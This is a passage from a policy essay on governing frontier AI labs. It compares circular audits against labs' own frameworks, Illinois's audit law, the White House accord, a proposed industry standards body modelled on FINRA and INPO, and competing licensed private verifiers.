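The auditor's ignorance could easily last for years. Suppose that five days of testing misses a serious problem in one release out of 20, and that 30 days misses one in only 100. Alder and Cedar each release four models a year and keep their original rules for three years, which gives 12 releases each. The chances that nothing goes wrong are:

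Cedar: 0.95^12 ≈ 54%
Alder: 0.99^12 ≈ 89%
both: 0.54 × 0.89 ≈ 48%

So almost half the time the auditor would see no failure at either lab, although Cedar's rule lets through five times as many problems. An auditor could learn this faster by testing Cedar's models for another 25 days after release and counting the problems found. But somebody would have to pay for that experiment, and an auditor doesn't need it to check whether Cedar kept its five-day promise.

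The approval rules never converge because they reflect how each company is run. The auditor can verify who signed, but has more trouble telling whether that person was free to refuse.

After round 3 an industry body might publish a standard that requires five days of testing and incident reports within 24 hours. Every lab would already do both, and a reader couldn't tell that the reporting rule came from evidence and the testing rule from competition. With all three labs at five days, the auditor could also no longer compare five days of testing with 30.

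### How a lab can pass with weak rules

If auditors check a lab only against its own framework, the lab can pass by promising very little. Ball raises this circularity objection himself and calls it legitimate. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines auditing as verifying a lab's safety and security claims and evaluating its practices against relevant standards. Without an accepted standard, an auditor can verify the claims but has no agreed basis for evaluating the practices. One reader of Ball's essay pointed out that American drug inspectors check manufacturers against prescribed manufacturing rules, and asked what the equivalent would be for an AI lab.

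Ball answers by repeating his premises about experience and the labs' knowledge, and adds that time is short. This is a good reason to start with circular audits if the alternative is no audits. An audit against a weak framework can still reveal that a lab has broken its commitments, and it gives outsiders access to the lab.

It is a weaker reason to expect the frameworks to become stricter. In the invented example, time and experience made one clause stricter and another easier, with the same auditor and the same labs. Ball's reply needs something that makes the rules stricter, and experience does that only where a weak rule fails often enough for people to notice.

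Audits may even push labs toward fewer and vaguer promises if breaking a promise carries a penalty and never having made it does not. A lab that promises 30 days of testing and takes 28 has violated its framework, while one that promises "appropriate" testing and takes three days has probably complied. The first lab's lawyers will recommend vaguer wording next year. OpenAI's California document omits the company's promise to halt development at the Critical level, which fits this pattern, whatever the reason.

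Congress could let auditors fail a lab that has kept all its own promises. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, licensed verifiers would evaluate whether a lab's framework keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds, according to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026). But until a standard defines acceptable risk, verifiers would have to rely on their own judgment.

### What restrains a lab in the meantime

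Until the labs' standards converge, publicity limits the labs somewhat. California requires them to publish changes to their standards within 30 days, and Illinois has adopted the same rule, so Alder couldn't cut its testing time from 30 days to five without employees, journalists and rivals finding out. But Cedar, whose rule was weak from the beginning, would never have to explain a change.

Ball relies mainly on commercial pressure. He expects large companies to avoid uncertified labs and insurers to refuse them coverage, even without government action. The government could add to that pressure by making certification mandatory, buying only from certified labs or giving them some protection from lawsuits. All this would give labs a strong reason to follow their frameworks, but not much reason to improve them as long as Cedar, with five days of testing, gets the same certificate as Alder,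 with 30.

LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* warns that auditors whom labs choose and pay may have an incentive to be lenient. Insurers might look more closely, since they pay when something goes wrong, and the paper proposes compulsory liability insurance for this reason.

Another reader of Ball's essay asked what gives an auditor leverage while a lab's framework matches its interests, and proposed a log of what the lab "declined at cost", such as a more profitable version of a model that it chose not to release or a training run it stopped early. A lab that merely complied with a permissive framework would have no such entries, so an auditor could learn something from the log that a compliance check can't reveal. The reader conceded that labs could game it. A lab could, for instance, list projects it had never seriously wanted, and an auditor would need to know the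 business well to spot them.

In mid-2026, the strongest restraint on labs was the government's willingness to keep a model from the public without stating its criteria. Ball objects to this. He would let the security agencies keep testing models, but he considers them unsuited to regulating labs. His plan would make releases more predictable, but it could also remove some of the pressure on labs several years before the audits become demanding enough to replace it.

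### What auditors will check in Illinois

Illinois has made a version of the circular audit compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to require outside audits of AI developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). It uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as California's SB 53. From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year.

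The auditor checks whether a lab complies with Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Under that section, every large lab must review its framework yearly, publish a report with each new model, and make no materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. Each lab must also follow its own framework, which covers the same ten topics as in California, again with no minimum content. The auditor therefore uses the statute to check paperwork and honesty, but uses the lab's own framework to check most of the substance. The law firm Akerman compares the approach to federal securities law, because the Act gives Illinois no power to decide which models are good or bad.

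Such audits could teach auditors a lot, but the law does little to help them share what they learn. The audit report must explain any material deviation from Section 10, and its recommendations concern how the lab can ensure compliance. An auditor who found Cedar's five days too short would have no duty to mention it. The required assessment of internal controls leaves auditors more room. It must cover whether the responsible senior staff have real authority, but the act doesn't otherwise define "internal controls", as DLA Piper notes, so an auditor could probably use other labs' practices as a comparison.

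Labs may also forbid auditors to take notes, copy documents or remove them from the premises. These limits protect trade secrets and security, but they make it harder to carry evidence from Alder to Birch. Such evidence may end up passing between labs mainly through the audit reports. Within 30 days of receiving a report, a lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy that describes the auditor's methods. The lab makes the redactions, and DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to see the full text. Auditors and rival labs could compare rules across the industry every year if the redactions are light, but heavy redactions would leave them little to compare except the verdicts.

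As in California, the framework must cover how the lab incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", so a practice the labs converge on can become legally binding. If the labs eventually agreed to report incidents within 24 hours, a lab whose framework promised to adopt industry consensus would have to do so, and its auditor could check. A lab whose framework described a more selective approach would have more freedom.

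The industry group NetChoice opposed the audits as "an impossible compliance obligation". The act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to have demonstrated competence, and NetChoice argued that for frontier AI neither the standards nor the competent auditors exist. That argument is fair for harder tasks, such as judging whether a safeguard works. But an auditor can check without new science whether a lab published a change within 30 days or gave testers the time it promised. Legislators moved the starting date from 2027 to 2028 and clarified who may act as an auditor after concerns from Anthropic and others, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

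The maximum penalty for a first violation is the same as in California, and it rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Even that is small for a frontier lab, so a bad report may hurt a lab mostly through how customers and insurers react, as Ball expects.

### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia agreed to a looser version of the same arrangement when they signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. Each company is to run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment and keep them from hacking other systems, with an internal team to check that the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator independently assesses the controls, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes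 all four layers).

Under the accord, the auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", a phrase quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides what is intended, which makes this more circular than the Illinois audit, where the auditor at least uses a text that the public can read. The accord sets no qualifications or independence rules for auditors and doesn't require anyone to publish the results, as the National Law Review points out. It also carries no penalties.

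The accord also leaves it to the companies to bring the standards together, by meeting regularly to establish standards and best practices. Ball expects auditors to do this, using what they learn inside the labs. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Six companies could therefore hire six auditors who each see one lab, and those auditors could not compare labs unless they shared their findings.

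On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls", and they will aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance with the accord.

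The auditors may therefore be in place a month before the standards they are supposed to check. This could be useful, because auditors who see a draft can point out rules that nobody will be able to verify. But any who help write the rules will later have to judge them.

The commitment to minimum standards could mean one minimum for all six companies or a separate one for each. Separate minimums would leave each company with its own standard, which is where Ball's plan begins. A common minimum would require the companies to converge within about four months, before a full round of audits, so it would mostly reflect what they were willing to accept from one another. The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the accord's steps into law. If Congress does so, it could adopt rules like the five-day clause even though no auditor could say whether they work.

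## The case for a standards body run by the industry

The White House accord commits six companies to meeting regularly to set standards, but creates no organisation for this. Demis Hassabis had proposed one in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026, when he was chief executive of Google DeepMind. He stopped running Google's AI efforts in August and is now Google DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Hassabis wants a body that the industry pays for and the federal government oversees. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since started planning one without the government, and much of the case for his version doesn't apply to theirs.

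### Hassabis's proposal

The board of Hassabis's Standards Body would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He doesn't say how many seats they would hold or who would appoint them. The industry would provide most of the money, because the body would have to compete with the labs for staff and buy enough computing power to test models on a large scale.

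The body would classify models as "frontier-class" by their benchmark scores. Its rules would apply to any company with such a model, wherever it is based. They would also cover open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that anyone can run and modify them. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt.

The body's powers would grow in stages:

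1. Labs voluntarily share each frontier model up to 30 days before release. The body works with federal agencies and national laboratories to test it for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception.
2. The body updates its tests, perhaps every quarter at first. It writes the early ones in consultation with the labs and later builds its own, which it keeps secret so that nobody can train a model to pass them.
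3. Once the procedure has proved "effective and robust", a frontier model has to pass it before its developer can deploy it in the American market.
4. If the situation becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

Thirty days is about as long as AEF-1 says an outside evaluation often needs. But "up to" thirty days sets no minimum, so SecureBio's four days with Astra would also satisfy the wording.

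The third stage would be the hardest to reach. Hassabis doesn't explain who decides that the procedure has proved itself. A compulsory test also needs a pass mark, so the body would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which the labs have avoided stating in numbers. And a private board can't ban a product, so Congress or a federal agency would have to forbid the release of models that fail.

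The proposal was popular with some of Hassabis's rivals, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, and the Trump administration was considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency for financial markets, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal.

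### How FINRA works

Both plans are modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. FINRA is a private organisation funded mainly by fees from the firms it regulates. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a broker who dislikes FINRA's rules can't leave and stay in business.

FINRA writes rules, sends examiners to check that members follow them, and fines, suspends or expels those that don't. The SEC can step in at each point. It must approve most new rules after a public comment period, and it can change existing rules on its own initiative. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC can also remove FINRA's directors and, in an extreme case, revoke its registration.

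Public governors outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board, but that doesn't fully settle whether the board is independent. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point to the concern that public members can also develop conflicts of interest, and that the board's attention then drifts away from the public's priorities.

In November 2026 FINRA fined a brokerage $4.2 million (A&O Shearman, *FINRA Fines Brokerage Firm $4.2 Million For Anti-Money Laundering*, 2026). FINRA found that the firm had approved more than 120,000 accounts without a reasonable basis for thinking it knew who the customers were. Over 50 customers had submitted a landscape photo instead of an identity document. The firm paid without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to fix its controls.

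FINRA could act because brokers have an established duty to identify their customers, and a photo of a landscape plainly doesn't meet it. An AI standards body would start with few rules that clear. The FINRA case was also slow, since the failures began in January 2020. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026), David Robinson, who recently left a leading post on OpenAI's safety team, says AI companies now measure the time between model generations in weeks.

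FINRA also depends on the SEC for its legal footing. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought the firm would probably win its argument that the Constitution doesn't let a private body put a company out of business without government review. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas has written a paper on whether a FINRA for AI would survive such a challenge (Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026). A body with the power to keep a model off the market would probably need a government agency overseeing it.

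### The plan for SAFA

A working group from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic has met since July, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that the three were working on a standards body and that the idea came from Hassabis's proposal (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Most of the public detail comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information for *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. That article reported on 24 September that the companies hoped to launch SAFA without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027.

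The fullest account of that story is in Chinese, by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*. It lists four tasks for SAFA:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- set rules for how labs report safety and security incidents;
- specify how labs should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made;
- certify independent auditors.

SAFA would therefore write standards and license the people who check them. It is unclear whether SAFA could punish anyone, because its enforcement powers have not been set out (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The working group also hadn't decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources for all the testing they think is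 needed.

Meta and many developers of open models would stay outside the first round of assessments. 李 adds that SAFA's standards might apply to them later, if their models become capable enough. It is unclear how SAFA would apply a standard to a company that had never joined, and its membership rules are undecided.

The people under discussion for the top posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. The working group also considered Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, as a scientific adviser, though it hadn't yet approached everyone on its list. Barnes would know the subject as well as anybody, but METR evaluates the labs' models, so she would be advising the body that decides who is qualified to do that work.

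The plan lost federal oversight, against the labs' wishes, when a White House draft executive order to create a public-private body stalled. Stan writes that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration, while 李 attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The two explanations are compatible, since officials had less reason to back an order that two prominent executives disliked. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards within the industry before the government did any more. Altman had already said that the leading labs must form a body even if Washington didn't support it.

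SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December 2026. One news aggregator reported that a body was formally announced in the autumn, but no better source confirms this, and the report may refer to OpenAI's statement of 15 September, which announced only work in progress. The White House statement on the accord meeting of 3 December, as CNA reported it, did not mention SAFA.

Until SAFA exists, the nearest thing to it is the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes technical reports on safety practice and gives its members a way to share information about threats. It does not certify auditors or discipline members. SAFA would go further on certification but start with fewer companies. Someone who had worked with the forum told The Information that a new body might not solve much,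 because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by founding another organisation.

### What a common body could learn

The argument for an industry body, like Ball's, starts from the claim that the labs know most about their own models. The government is poorly placed to take over. Frazier argues that its existing systems are not suited to detecting the risks or judging whether the labs' safeguards are adequate. Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom held senior AI posts in the federal government, agree that expertise in testing frontier models has concentrated in the private sector.

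An industry body could also pool what the labs know, which Ball's auditors could not easily do. With money from the invented labs Alder, Birch and Cedar, it could pay for the extra testing of Cedar's models that their auditor had no need to run, then publish the number of problems found without naming the lab. It could also collect incident reports from every member, so Alder wouldn't have to wait a year to learn from an auditor that Birch had lost its computer logs.

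The body could probably move faster than ISO, but it may lose part of this advantage if a supervisor has to approve its standards. The SEC can take up to 240 days to decide on a contested FINRA rule, which is too slow for tests that change every quarter. A federal supervisor could avoid this delay by approving the method for choosing tests and letting the body choose the tests.

A single text would also help auditors, who could use it at every lab and compare the results. It might become partly binding in California and Illinois, where a lab that had promised to follow industry consensus could face a penalty for ignoring SAFA's text, even though no public official had approved it. This makes SAFA a plausible author of a canonical standard, and it also makes it more important who takes part in writing it.

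### Rules that members can comfortably meet

How strict a common standard is depends partly on how members vote. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar found a standards body while their testing periods are still 30, 15 and five days, and each lab opposes any rule stricter than its own practice. If all three must agree, the longest testing period they can require is five days. If a majority is enough, it is 15, because Alder and Birch can outvote Cedar. A board with a majority of public members could choose 30, or ask why none of the labs tests for 60. But Cedar can leave a voluntary body, and its threat to leave may persuade the others to accept five.

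The accord gives this worry some support. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* finds that the accord's commitments do not go much further than what the labs had already promised. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary newsletter, makes the stronger claim that every signatory already operates all four layers of control. One short document, signed under a president who opposes regulation, is weak evidence of what a permanent body would write, but it doesn't suggest that the companies push each other very hard.

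Hassabis's answer is to make the body more independent over time, through its secret tests and the outside experts on its board. Proponents can also argue that a minimum standard helps even if the best labs already exceed it, because it makes the others improve, but that works only if the others take part. SAFA's three founders already had better grades than Meta and xAI in the 2025 safety index. If Meta stays outside at first, SAFA's minimum will initially apply to companies that already exceed it.

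Nguyen and colleagues want money from outside the industry to pay for writing standards. They compare a body funded by the labs to the credit-rating agencies, which took money from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Under their proposal, the labs would pay for shared testing tools, and separate institutions with a record of public service, such as the RAND research organisation, would carry out the evaluations. Each lab would also sign one multi-year agreement covering both its payments and access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either. This seems better than relying on the board's composition, though the proposal doesn't say who would supply the outside money.

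### Rivals and open models

Companies outside the group also see a danger in letting the leading labs shape the rules. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the dominant American labs a "cartel" in September. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who gets to write them. The French company Mistral said that some incumbents were pushing for rules "designed to favour them over competitors" (The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’*). Both companies have an interest in the argument too, because weaker rules would save them money.

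A safety rule can keep rivals out even if the people who wrote it mean well. A lab that must report every incident within 24 hours needs staff on call all year, which costs a small company about as much as a large one. Hassabis also wants labs to work with his proposed standards body on critical weaknesses found after release. This duty would be much harder for developers of open models to meet. Google can add a filter to a model that runs on its own computers, but the developer of an open model can't repair copies that strangers have already downloaded. The duty may still be justified, since a dangerous model that nobody can recall is a good reason for caution.

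Hassabis tries to limit the burden by exempting weaker models and giving open-source developers a place on the board. Under his plan, a start-up would be free of the rules until it became a serious competitor. Its models would also start to be dangerous at that point, so the threshold is in roughly the right place. But in SAFA's case, a body founded by three of the start-up's competitors would pick the benchmarks, and so decide which companies cross the threshold.

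### Antitrust law

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. On 18 September four paying subscribers brought a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to improve their products more slowly. The labs may not have made such an agreement. The plaintiffs cite as evidence the executives' public support for Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They don't object to a lab slowing down on its own. The Indian Express compares this to carmakers, which may each decide to add a safety feature but may not agree together to stop building faster cars.

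A standards body would take on less risk if it wrote test methods and left release dates to its members. Hassabis's version could also coordinate a slowdown, and even his 30-day review could delay several competitors' products by agreement.

Existing law gives only partial protection, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh the benefits of standard-setting against the harm to competition, and can reduce the damages a plaintiff wins. To qualify, an organisation needs the same open and balanced procedure as a formal standards body, and its protection doesn't extend to the companies that take part. A closed group of three labs would therefore get less help from the act than a committee that let in Cohere and Mistral.

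The labs have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The labs may not need such a broad exemption for ordinary safety work. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for that work than the debate suggests. The Center for AI Safety suggests that the accord's sentence about regular meetings could itself work as a waiver. That sentence might discourage the government from suing, but a voluntary accord gives no clear protection against subscribers who sue on their own.

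Brokers are better protected from antitrust claims because the SEC supervises them. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that members of the New York Stock Exchange could agree on fixed commissions without breaking antitrust law, because Congress had given the SEC power over those rates. A federal supervisor with similar authority over AI standards could give the labs some of the same protection, as well as the power to enforce their rules.

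### What nuclear utilities accepted after Three Mile Island

Robinson calls self-policing "no substitute for hard law". Proponents can reply that hard law hasn't come. Tam reports in *United States* that several bills in Congress would impose mandatory requirements, but none had become law by late November. Proponents can also point to an industry whose private body became strict without any legal power to punish its members.

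In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission recommended that the industry set and police its own standards of excellence, and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. Every company that ran a nuclear power plant in the United States joined.

About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other utilities spends roughly two weeks at a plant. They watch the operators work, interview staff and grade the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but it has shown them to the industry's assembled chief executives, so the head of a badly run utility had to face peers who knew its grades. The political scientist Joseph Rees described this pressure in his 1994 history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*. Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell steeply over the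 following two decades, but the federal regulator had also tightened its rules, and the effects are hard to separate.

Peer pressure had limits even there. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's criticism carried much more weight after the shutdown. Its president condemned the plant's management in a letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

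The utilities accepted strict reviews under conditions that the labs mostly don't share:

| Condition | Nuclear utilities | Frontier labs in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator that can stop operations | The NRC licenses every power reactor and can shut it down | No federal agency licenses models |
| An insurer behind the reviews | A mutual insurer that the utilities own requires INPO membership and considers its grades when setting premiums | No equivalent |
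| A shared bill for accidents | After a large accident, federal law makes every reactor operator contribute to the damages | Rivals owe nothing and may gain customers |
| Little competition | When INPO began, most utilities were local monopolies that could recover safety costs through regulated prices | The labs compete for the same customers and staff |
| Comparable measurements | Plants can count shutdowns, radiation doses and equipment failures | Evaluators disagree about how to score the same model |

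The regulator probably mattered most. Utilities that did badly in INPO's reviews could expect trouble from the NRC, and those that policed themselves well could hope for fewer new federal rules. The labs briefly faced similar pressure in the summer of 2026, when the government was restricting individual models and support for a standards body was broad. That pressure has since eased, so a lab that finds SAFA's rules inconvenient has less to fear from leaving.

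The labs share some of the nuclear utilities' fear that an accident at one company will hurt the rest. A disaster at one lab would probably lead to strict laws for all of them, much as another meltdown could have ended nuclear power in the United States. But a utility in Ohio lost no customers by telling one in Georgia how to prevent an accident, while a lab that explains how it changed its training to stop a model misbehaving may give a competitor part of its advantage.

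INPO missed a serious problem even under good conditions. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's steel lid. The damage had gone on for several years without INPO's reviewers or the NRC catching it. Both were looking for corrosion, which engineers understand far better than anyone understands deception by an AI model.

Congress would have to create a regulator, but the labs could meet one of the other missing conditions themselves by founding an insurer that they own, as the nuclear utilities own theirs. The insurer could charge higher premiums to any member that failed a SAFA review. Because each lab would pay something for its rivals' accidents, it would have a financial reason to want strict reviews.

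## The case for licensed private bodies that compete under public goals

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University, proposes that several private regulators write competing standards, whereas an industry body would write one for all its members. Under her proposal for "regulatory markets", the government decides how safe AI has to be and licenses private regulators to work out how to achieve that level of safety. Every developer must then buy oversight from one of them. Laws passed in California and Connecticut and a bill in Congress draw on this idea, but none of the three contains the whole scheme.

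### Who writes what

Suppose the government required that skilled testers trying to get a model's help with a biological weapon succeed at most 10 times in 10,000. One private regulator might make its clients filter every answer. A rival might accept looser filters if staff reviewed suspicious accounts. A developer could hire either, and the government would check whether the models met the target. The government would write the outcome standard and license the regulators, while each regulator would write its own process standard and check that its clients followed it.

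Like the other proposals for private rules, this one starts from the claim that officials know less about frontier AI than the industry does. LawAI also reports the argument that competition gives private regulators a reason to keep their standards current.

Dean Ball's 2026 plan starts from the labs' own frameworks, but his earlier *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is closer to Hadfield's proposal. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that chose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability for their customers' misuse of their models. A tort is a wrong, such as carelessness that injures someone, for which the victim can sue for damages. If a criminal used a model to shut down a hospital's computers, harmed patients might sue the developer and argue that reasonable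 safeguards would have stopped him. Certification would protect the developer from that suit. It would not obviously help a lab whose model broke into another company's systems during the lab's own tests, because no customer would have misused the model.

Each private body would check that developers met a "heightened standard of care", and the bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Ball puts less weight than Hadfield on a public target. He wants a system that sets out how to solve problems without fixing the goal in advance, and he takes no position on which private approach is best. The private bodies would therefore set more of the standard, and would probably make much of the judgment about how much risk is acceptable. He also expects them to pass safety research between labs, which might break antitrust law if they shared it directly.

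### What California enacted

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026, as the bill's author announced in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. LawAI reports that the bill failed, but it was describing a version with a liability shield, which the signed bill does not contain.

Under an early version of SB 813, the Attorney General would have designated private certifiers for three years at a time (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The enacted text contains no such presumption (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). It makes an audit that follows a standard identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. The developer can offer the audit as evidence, and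 the plaintiff can argue that the auditor was careless.

The rest of the law is also modest. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). Each applicant proposes the benchmarks and methods it would use. To help identify standards, the agency convenes working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Developers don't have to hire an IVO, and the law sets no safety target for IVOs to pursue. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. On the same day, Newsom signed a companion bill that creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

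Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the IVO model, was the source of the bill, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). Ball was a fellow there when he published his proposal. Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no donations from corporations, including frontier labs.

### Connecticut's pilot and the FRONTIER Act

Connecticut has created a pilot for up to five IVOs, which will run from October 2027 to March 2031. According to the official bill analysis (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), each applicant must propose its own definition of acceptable risk, the metrics for measuring it and the target levels. The state's consumer protection commissioner then decides whether to approve the applicant. Fathom instead describes the state as setting safety goals while the IVOs write the technical criteria.

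Under Hadfield's scheme, elected governments decide how much risk is acceptable, and private experts work out how to meet that level. Connecticut lets the experts draft both, so two IVOs could propose different acceptable levels for the same danger. The state can still veto a proposal, and asking private bodies to propose levels may be the quickest way to get any specific figure, since the labs have avoided giving one. Despite the pilot's departure from her scheme, Hadfield has praised it for turning her concept into a "working framework".

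Developers that choose to take part can use their verification as evidence when sued over an injury or property damage, but only for a danger that the verification covered. They lose this benefit if they acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored corrections it required. The evidence is inadmissible when the Attorney General or a state agency brings the case. A safe harbor normally protects firms that meet certain conditions from liability. An earlier bill contained a safe harbor programme, but senators removed it when they added the first version of the pilot, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). So neither state offers the bargain at the centre of Ball's proposal.

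The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have made large developers hire IVOs licensed by the director of CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). It would also have shielded the IVOs from liability, as IAPP's *A view from DC* notes. That might attract more firms to the work, but an IVO that victims can't sue has less reason to be strict.

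The draft's successor, the FRONTIER Act, reached the House on 23 July. According to BillTrack50, it would subject the largest developers to continuing assessment by licensed IVOs and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model posing an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override state laws that impose new auditing duties on developers, probably including the Illinois audits. PolicyRisk puts the threshold at $5 billion in revenue and adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would monitor whether the country had enough IVOs. The bill was still before House committees in September (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)).

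| Scheme | Who decides what is safe enough | Who writes the detailed rules | Must developers take part? | What a developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield's regulatory markets | Government | Competing private regulators | Yes | It meets a legal duty |
| Ball's 2025 proposal | Mostly the private bodies, under government oversight | Competing private bodies | No | Protection from suits over customers' misuse |
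| California's SB 813 | The law sets no target | IVOs propose methods, and the state identifies standards | No | Evidence that a court may weigh |
| Connecticut's pilot | Each IVO proposes a level, and the state approves the IVO | IVOs | No | Evidence in some private suits |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | IVOs judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Each developer writes its own framework | Yes, if very large | It meets a legal duty |

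Of the proposals, the FRONTIER Act is the most similar to Hadfield's on compulsion but the least similar on who writes the rules. Its IVOs would resemble the auditors in Ball's 2026 plan, but they could also find a framework inadequate.

### How competition could find a better standard

As long as nobody knows which safeguards work, several private regulators can try different sets at once, and a regulator that finds one of its rules is bad can drop it without persuading a national committee. A regulator that achieves the same level of safety with less delay can attract clients from its rivals, so it has a reason to look for cheaper methods that work.

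The invented target for biological weapons shows how this could happen. Suppose testers make 10,000 attempts against the models under each regulator. They succeed four times under the regulator that requires filters and 25 times under the one that relies on account reviews. The second regulator has exceeded the limit of 10, so the government can tell it to improve or lose its licence. This works without the government or the developers knowing in advance that filters would do better, but it requires a result that testers can measure often, on models that behave in tests as they would in real use.

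Harms that are rare or that nobody can count are a much bigger problem for the argument. Connecticut's pilot will face this problem. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) requires the Department of Consumer Protection to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it starts, including whether it met its harm-reduction targets. Suppose the IVOs had 20 models under verification for the whole period, and one model in 50 caused serious harm each year. The chance of no serious harm over those 25 model-years would be 0.98^25, or about 60%. The evaluators could report no serious harm without learning whether any IVO's standard was better than having none.

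Developers' choices would also distort the comparison. If the most careful lab picked the strictest regulator, its models might have fewer accidents because of the lab's care rather than the regulator's requirements. With only a handful of frontier labs, five IVOs would have about one each, so an observer could hardly tell the effect of the standard from the effect of the lab.

### Why a developer may pick the easiest certifier

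IVOs compete for developers' business, so the worry that labs will favour lenient auditors applies to them too. LawAI considers this the key flaw in such schemes.

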